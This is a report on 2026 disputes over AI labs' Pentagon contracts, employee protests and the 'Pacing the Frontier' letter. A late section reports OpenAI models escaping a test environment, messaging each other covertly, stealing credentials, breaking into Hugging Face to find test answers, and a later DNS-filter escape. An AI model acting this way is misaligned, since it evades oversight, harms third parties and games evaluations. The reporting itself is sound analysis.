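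Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. At a staff meeting that afternoon, just after Trump's order, he said that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging and that the government was willing to write those red lines into the contract. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported from a source at the meeting that one of OpenAI's national security officials told staff Anthropic's talks had failed because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. A few hours later Altman announced the agreement.

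OpenAI reached the agreement on the day of the deadline but may not have signed it then, since Tom's Hardware reported that no formal contract existed yet. The company showed some of the solidarity that the letter's signers had asked for. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic. But the signers had asked the two companies to hold out together, and OpenAI settled within about a day of the first reports of their letter.

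### Did OpenAI accept what Anthropic had refused?

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company argued that its agreement protected these limits better than Anthropic's had, because OpenAI would run its own safety systems, keep its models in the cloud instead of on devices such as drones, and involve engineers with security clearances in the work.

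The contract wording is harder to reconcile with that claim. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the clause on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in keeping with a list of existing laws. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's clauses mostly restated the law, an approach Amodei had said was inadequate.

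OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood in 2026, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules later. In the passage it published, though, only the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons carries a date, and the sentence that cites it is about testing. The cloud restriction is a better safeguard, because a weapon that must work without a network connection could not use a model that runs only in a data centre. But the restriction would not stop a connected system from using the model to choose a target.

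Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman's supporters could reply that a company inside the classified networks, with its own engineers and software, has more control than one that the Pentagon has thrown out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because they cannot see how the safeguards work in practice.

### A new clause and a resignation

On Monday, March 2, Altman told employees in an internal post that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal the previous Friday. He wrote that the company had been trying to calm the dispute, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then published the post on X, along with new contract language he had worked out with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.

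The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data that the government buys. The original had mentioned only "private information", which could have left out location records and browsing histories from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei had described this gap four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The clauses on weapons did not change. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental.

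Altman faced his staff again on Tuesday. He called the rushed announcement a mistake but said that OpenAI could not judge which military operations were good or bad, CNN reported. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes employees pressing him hard, and Altman telling them that they had little influence over how the military would use the technology. He also warned that xAI might offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Some employees at the meeting were frustrated that people were treating Anthropic as heroic when its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir had drawn little scrutiny.

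Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI since joining from Meta in November 2024, announced her resignation on March 7. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not object to defence work in principle. In a follow-up quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, she called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost", because the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. Several headlines called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected its story to say that someone else led that division. She is the only employee known to have left over the deal in those weeks.

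### Employees or customers?

Customers were protesting at the same time as staff. Some cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The Decoder treats the employees' public criticism and the cancellations as together enough to get OpenAI's attention. Three days passed between the announcement and the new wording, so the order of events does little to separate the effects of the two protests.

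Altman's remarks point more towards customers. At the Tuesday meeting he spoke of "extremely difficult brand consequences", according to TBPN Digest (2026), and brand damage occurs mainly among the public. The cancellations were also immediately visible and sent people to the competitor that had refused the deal. OpenAI earned far more from its ordinary customers than the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 award.

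The evidence for staff influence is weaker but not negligible. Altman wrote his explanation for employees first and the public second, and he held two staff meetings about the deal in five days. He knew from the 2023 revolt what losing his researchers would mean. However, no one is known to have threatened to leave before the amendment, and Kalinowski resigned five days after it, so her departure cannot have caused it.

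The Pentagon agreed to the added wording quickly because it thought it was giving up nothing. An official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

OpenAI kept the deal but narrowed its terms on surveillance. That change was probably due mostly to customers and outside critics, and partly to staff. Employees may have had more influence before the deal, when Altman was promising them the same red lines as Anthropic. But he had his own reasons to want those red lines, and no account from inside the negotiations shows how much employees influenced him.

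### The employees' brief

On March 3, Hegseth signed the determination that made the Pentagon's designation formal. Anthropic received notice the next day, and on March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits soon afterwards.

Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signing in a personal capacity, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case give the court their views. The employees argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. More than 100 Google AI employees had written to him in February asking for the same red lines.

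The brief was an unusual act of support for a competitor, but it was not collective dissent in the sense used here. The signers opposed a government decision that OpenAI's management had also publicly opposed. They asked nothing of their employers and risked less at work than the people who had signed the February letter. Dean's name carried weight partly because a senior Google executive was unlikely to be leading a protest against Google.

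### Anthropic's case since March

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because the Pentagon had used two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The cases have gone in opposite directions. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that the government had acted illegally. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model.

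The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend it while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the fact that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform when needed. They also rejected the argument that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, because in their view it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

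That reasoning makes it riskier for a company to grant what the February signers wanted. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and still bid for other defence work. Under the appeals court's ruling, a company that insists on its staff's red lines risks losing both the contract in question and its place in other firms' work for the Pentagon. An executive who privately agreed with the letter would have to weigh that risk, and the Pentagon can use it to press every laboratory after punishing one.

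The ruling is not final. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and on November 20 it was still waiting for an answer. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

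## Google's classified Pentagon agreement, 2026

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on April 27, 2026, two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Some employees had spent those months trying to prevent it. One of them, Alex Turner, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 9. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes in unusual detail the campaign, which took place mostly in private messages and meetings.

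Press reports confirm the public parts of Turner's account, including the petition, the court brief and the main terms of the agreement. He is the only source for the private parts. But he admits that he failed, and people rarely invent their own failures, so he is probably more reliable about what he tried than about the few effects he credits to himself.

### The search for one irreplaceable person

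Turner's campaign began over immigration enforcement. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he looked for the most effective way to stop the sales. He ruled out a petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He also doubted that sit-ins, strikes or even a mass resignation of engineers would work, since he assumed executives had prepared for them.

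Turner then argued that a few people drive progress at an AI laboratory and are very hard to replace, so Google might accept losing 100 research engineers but give in to ten of its top people, or even one. Belfield had attributed AI researchers' early successes to a general shortage of specialists. Turner applied the same idea to a market in which he thought only the very best were still scarce.

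Turner preferred that one person threaten to leave rather than several. If a group of senior staff made the threat, Pichai could offer a few of them very large bonuses to stay. The others would not know who had accepted, and each would begin to doubt that leaving would achieve anything. By contrast, at OpenAI in 2023, where Microsoft had offered everyone a job, each new signature on the employees' letter made their threat to leave more credible.

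Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and 30th employee, who was one of the leaders of Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful" and, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), had posted in February that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. In 2018 he had also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner therefore believed he was asking for nothing new, because he read the pledge as requiring Dean to leave if Google gave the military its AI without binding limits on such weapons.

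The plan depended entirely on Dean's willingness to make the threat. Dean could have found another job in a day, but people often become irreplaceable by staying at a company for many years, and those people may be the least willing to leave.

### The petition to Dean and the court brief

Turner wrote to Dean on February 9. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

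The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum before the lunch, and Turner shifted his focus from the immigration contracts to the military agreement that Google was reportedly close to signing. At a conference in Paris that week, he asked Stuart Russell, a prominent AI scientist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, to support Anthropic publicly. Turner says Russell agreed on stage to push the association that ran the conference for a statement and promised a poll of its members, but neither the statement nor the poll happened.

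On February 26 Turner posted a message on DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising in its large channels, so he privately asked the people who had reacted to sign a petition to Dean.

By his count, about 250 people in Google's AI divisions signed within a day or two. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* put the number at more than 100 and quoted the signers asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Both figures could be right if the reporters saw an early version, since a petition that spread through private messages could easily have doubled in a day.

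The signers wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's two red lines for Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Turner later regretted asking that only Americans be protected from surveillance, and came to think he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

On March 9 Dean took his one public step, signing the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he asked Dean to sign and recruited 8 of the 18 signers from DeepMind. He also sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that the company file its own brief, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

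When Turner raised the subject with senior managers that month, they told him not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use". He answered with a long memo predicting that they would accept it, citing Google's large government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the administration on smaller matters. He doesn't think he persuaded anyone. The managers' assurances may have harmed his campaign more than open opposition would have, because senior people who believed that Google would refuse had no reason to risk anything.

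### Twenty-five pages of contract terms

Turner assumed that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. Dean would then need a precise answer, because a vague one could lead to a contract that only looked better. Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed.

The proposal would have barred the government from using Google's AI to select targets without human control or to build profiles of people without a specific reason to suspect them. It would have allowed other military uses, including missile defence. A review body of seven members, two of them from Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts but could not have delayed a deal by more than ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed that they had done so. They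 could also have dissolved it, but only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved violations.

These rules were a response to Google rewriting its AI Principles in 2025 without asking its staff. Turner wanted employees to find out when executives overruled their own ethics reviewers, though he did not expect to prevent it. He also included some demands he was ready to trade away, such as letting the body appeal to Alphabet's board.

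Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On April 1 Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted all its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" by early July, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him an assessment.

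Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms even if Google had proposed them. He thinks proposing them would still have helped, because it would have given Google a stated reason to walk away and perhaps a basis for a common position with OpenAI and Anthropic. By April a common position was unlikely, since OpenAI had already signed.

### The letter to Pichai

In April, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was negotiating an agreement like OpenAI's. On April 27, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post article reprinted in News India Times. A DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the number had reached about 1,000.

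Employees at DeepMind coordinated the letter. The Irish Times reported that two-fifths of the signers worked in the AI division and a similar share in Google Cloud, which would sell the service. More than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents, and about two-thirds gave their names. Two-fifths of the 600 signers is about 240 people, close to Turner's count for the petition to Dean and not far above the 200 who signed the DeepMind letter in 2024. They may not be the same people, but the number of employees in Google's AI laboratory willing to sign such a letter seems to have grown little in two years.

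The signers went further than the petition to Dean. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, including uses nobody would object to, because the company could not see what the military did on classified networks. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts drew the line in the wrong place.

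Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google amended its Pentagon contract the same day. Like the Microsoft employees who opposed the JEDI bid, the signers were almost certainly too late. The petition to Dean had come two months earlier, when Google could still have refused without breaking a promise. Google had not announced the agreement to staff, so Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

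### What Google signed

The Information reported the terms of the agreement. Reuters summarized them in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify them. A person familiar with the agreement confirmed it to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), and Google confirmed that it had amended its contract.

The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system is "not intended" for, and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

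The sentence uses "should", while contracts normally use "shall" for an obligation. Critics of the deal read it as a statement of what both sides hope for, which Google could not enforce in court. The agreement, as reported, also leaves "appropriate" undefined. Read literally, the phrase about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. The sentence would then not discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises.

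| | OpenAI (published passages, after the March amendment) | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | Bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" these without appropriate oversight |
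| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to adjust them on request |

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, while Google's contained none. He also said that if a safeguard in Google's models stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other clauses may undermine its assurances.

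The difference in wording between Google's and OpenAI's contracts is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's weapons clause mostly restates existing policy and American law binds the Pentagon whatever either contract says. The filters, which Google has agreed to help loosen, probably matter more. If Google cannot see how the military uses its models, a model's refusal is the only limit that applies at the moment of use.

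Supporters of the deal can point out that current models are poorly suited to running weapons. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan opposed the agreement but accepted that the models were too slow and too large to put inside a drone. He worried that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems and that its terms would be very hard to tighten later.

### The Pentagon's distrust and the drone contest

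Past protests had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. The New York Times reported on March 18 that they worried the company might back out again, as it had from Project Maven in 2018. Google employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic had added to their concern. Turner believes he contributed to this hesitation because he had recruited Dean and several other signers.

He may be right, but the hesitation lasted only weeks, and the Pentagon had a reason to overcome it because its AI chief didn't want to depend on a single supplier. Distrust could even have weakened the employees' position. A company known for giving in to its staff has to work harder to look dependable, and could do so by accepting terms that a competitor resisted. No account of the negotiations shows that this happened, though Google did concede more than OpenAI.

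There is better evidence that Google still turned down some weapons work. The day after the agreement, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest on February 11, after submitting a successful proposal. The Pentagon wanted technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg saw show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the full report, adds that several Google workers on the project were disappointed. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review.

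The withdrawal came two weeks before the petition to Dean, so neither of the 2026 letters can have caused it. It may be a late result of the Maven campaign, because Google set up its internal reviews after that protest. Eight years later, a review seems to have stopped a military project, even though the company had by then deleted its pledge against weapons. Procedural changes rarely produce such clear results. But Google gave up only a place in a contest, and it may also have had commercial reasons.

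Google's ethics review does not seem to follow Anthropic's red lines either. Anthropic also entered the drone contest, having decided that its proposal did not cross those lines, but the organisers did not select it. They selected OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, among others.

The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* interprets the two decisions together as drawing a line between building a weapon and selling access to a general model. Google's reviewers can apply that distinction to a contest whose purpose the Pentagon has announced, but not to classified uses they aren't told about. Turner makes the same objection but accepts that the review has some power.

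### Google's case for the agreement

Google has defended the agreement mainly by presenting it as a small change. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended an existing contract and was giving the Pentagon access to its models, not developing special ones, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson also said Google still shared the consensus in government and industry against using AI to spy on Americans en masse or to run autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

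Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. Kent Walker, who had defended Nimbus to staff in 2024, wrote the memo, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and said many colleagues did not know the agreement existed.

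Google could also point out that it had competitors, so refusing would probably not have denied the military a capable model. On May 1 the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The government's treatment of Anthropic had also just shown that refusing could harm a company. There is a serious democratic argument for the clause on vetoes as well, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a supplier's managers.

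Hassabis has given a more personal justification. He first wanted rules that would protect DeepMind's technology without relying on trust. Later he worked to build trust inside Google so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up. Turner answers that the classified agreement was the clearest test that influence would ever face, and that it produced no binding limit. He allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but outsiders cannot check this, which is why Turner wants written rules and eventually legislation.

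### The union bid

Nolan (2026) reported on May 5, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that DeepMind staff in London had also put pressure on Google by asking it to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said 98 percent had backed the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted, and it did not say how many members it had there. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people.

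The employees wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI and to restore the pledge it had deleted in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

Google replied that it had received the unions' letter, that the process was at an early stage with no vote to unionise, and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. The letter gave the company ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks, after which they would begin a legal process to compel recognition. British law would give the unions less than they were asking for, because a union that wins recognition through the legal process can bargain over pay, hours and holidays,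 but not over which armies the employer supplies. One DeepMind researcher had a more modest view of what a union could do, telling Nolan that staff influence had always worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue. A research strike might do that, particularly at a laboratory racing to keep up with its rivals, but only if enough of the people who build Gemini joined it.

### The resignations and Dean's departure

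Turner could no longer work after Google signed, and left on June 9 without another job. René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android platform security, resigned the same month. His farewell note, which Business Today (2026) quotes from Business Insider, was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". He called his departure unavoidable after the Pentagon agreement, but also accused the company of quietly abandoning its goal of carbon neutrality. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reported that he had joined Google nearly a decade earlier.

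Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, left in early October. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, he left because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work and for safely developing much more powerful AI in future. He said the company seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them.

According to Biddle, Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had pressed her DeepMind team over Nimbus, stopped working the day after news of the agreement broke, using sick leave and holiday. She had signed the April letter, and she formally resigned on October 20. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, has safe channels for staff to raise concerns, and forbids retaliation. Slashdot's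 *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) repeats the BBC's finding that several people had recently left DeepMind or were about to.

About a dozen employees resigned over Maven in 2018, and the press learned of them all at once. In 2026 the known resignations came one at a time over more than four months, all after Google had signed the agreement. They embarrassed the company, but none of those who left had the standing that Turner's plan required. Google is not known to have changed the agreement in response.

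Dean, who did have that standing, left Google in August, although Pichai tried to keep him. No public information connects his departure to the Pentagon agreement. Turner thinks Dean honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, whatever his reasons.

Turner also believes that Dean never threatened to resign before the deal, because Turner would expect such a threat to have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. This assumes that the threat would have worked, which is what Turner was trying to test. Dean may have threatened to resign in private without success, since Google had reason to fear the government as well as the loss of its chief scientist.

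## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026

On July 28, 2026, three months after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter about the speed of AI development. Some signatories had also protested against military contracts, including Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind that October. But this letter had management's support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

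### A request to Washington

Pacing the Frontier (2026) said that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

The letter's only request was that Washington back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not describe the tools. Experts told Nolan that companies wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was slowing down at once, and some of the experts compared this to nuclear arms control.

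The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made it easier to sign. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could support the letter without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter's vagueness played down the danger, because "emerging risks" could mean either that summer's security failures or human extinction.

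### The signers

Employees ran the initiative with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Reuters. Encode had co-sponsored California's SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list, lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from smaller laboratories and other companies. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several Anthropic co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 and now ran his own laboratory.

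Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers (267) withheld their names. This is surprising because two of the main employers endorsed the letter, and some of the anonymous signers worked at those two companies. They may have signed before they knew their company would support it.

Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the first evening's signatures by each company's LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Even at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Many probably had not got round to it, so the low percentages in the contract campaigns may also be weak evidence of what the other employees thought.

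### Was it a protest?

The signers at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government for something their managers also wanted, rather than objecting to a decision by their employer, so they risked very little. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

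At Meta, signing the letter was closer to dissent. The company declined to comment on it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk he called "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter, so it exposed disagreement at the top of the company as well as among the staff.

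Critics questioned the executives' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The letter argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law, an obstacle that Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, mentioned when he signed. This gives them a good reason to want the government involved. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought the laboratories should start designing the mechanisms for slowing AI without waiting for the government.

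Others suspected that the large laboratories wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI's behaviour that month only partly fits this suspicion, because it also signed a Microsoft-organised letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign Microsoft's letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signers wanted an international effort because China might not wait, but their letter gave no indication of how to persuade China to join.

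### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 21, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one program that connected their environment to the outside, used it to reach the internet, and searched for the answers to the test.

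OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows the trouble started much earlier. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on a shared server. In early July they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server without understanding what the messages meant, and the agents soon found a new way to communicate. From July 10 they shared stolen credentials and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of them already had the correct answers to the test but wrongly believed these would not be enough to pass.

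The breach may have prompted the letter, and it certainly alarmed people who signed. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown the need to put more resources into alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend. Nolan and other reporters presented the letter as a response to the breach.

There is better evidence that the letter was already being prepared before the breach. The text does not mention the breach, and its main concern is automated research, which Anthropic had raised in June. Anthropic cited its own research from that month when it endorsed the letter. One week is also a short time to agree on wording with OpenAI and collect more than a thousand signatures at competing companies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits the term "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher.

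The breach probably brought the letter more signatures and far more attention, while the idea came from the debate Anthropic opened in June. Nobody has published the date of the first draft, which would settle the question.

### OpenAI stops training twice

On August 18, soon after the letter, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But Axios, covering the letter in late July, reported Altman as saying that the breach had already forced OpenAI to pause training, so at least part of the slowdown began too early for the letter to have caused it. OpenAI itself attributes its new safeguards to the breach and to the capabilities of its coming Astra model.

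OpenAI paused training a second time after another escape. On September 20, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July but abandoned the training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Training resumed on October 1.

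OpenAI titled its September report "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities", which sounds like an echo of the letter. That is weak evidence that the letter influenced the company, since the word "pacing" originally came from inside OpenAI. The pauses partly answer Sinofsky. A leading laboratory could stop some of its work on its own for a couple of weeks, but that doesn't show it could sustain a stop for a year.

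Employees had more visible influence through means other than the letter. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The article linked his new caution to public warnings from former researchers, resignations and the security incidents, but not to the letter. The next day, September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow their release of more powerful tools.

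On September 28 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain had signed the July letter, but judging whether a model is safe to release was already her job. Researchers changed this decision through the company's ordinary review, without needing a petition.

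### What the government did

The Trump administration was controlling the release of some models before the letter appeared. That summer it had forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The letter's mention of building on existing work to monitor releases refers to these controls.

On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Tucker connects these measures to the escapes. The clearest link between the letter and a proposal in Washington came from Representative Ted Lieu, who tied the letter to a bill for an AI kill switch.

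On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. No known report credits the letter with the accord. The commitments are also quite different from what the letter's signers requested, because they cover how each company checks itself and do not create an international way to slow everyone down. If governments later agreed on such a system, auditors could become part of it.

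Such a system would need inspectors whom rival companies and foreign governments trusted. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent, so the request makes it harder to imagine China accepting the centre's findings.

### Three dismissals and a second letter

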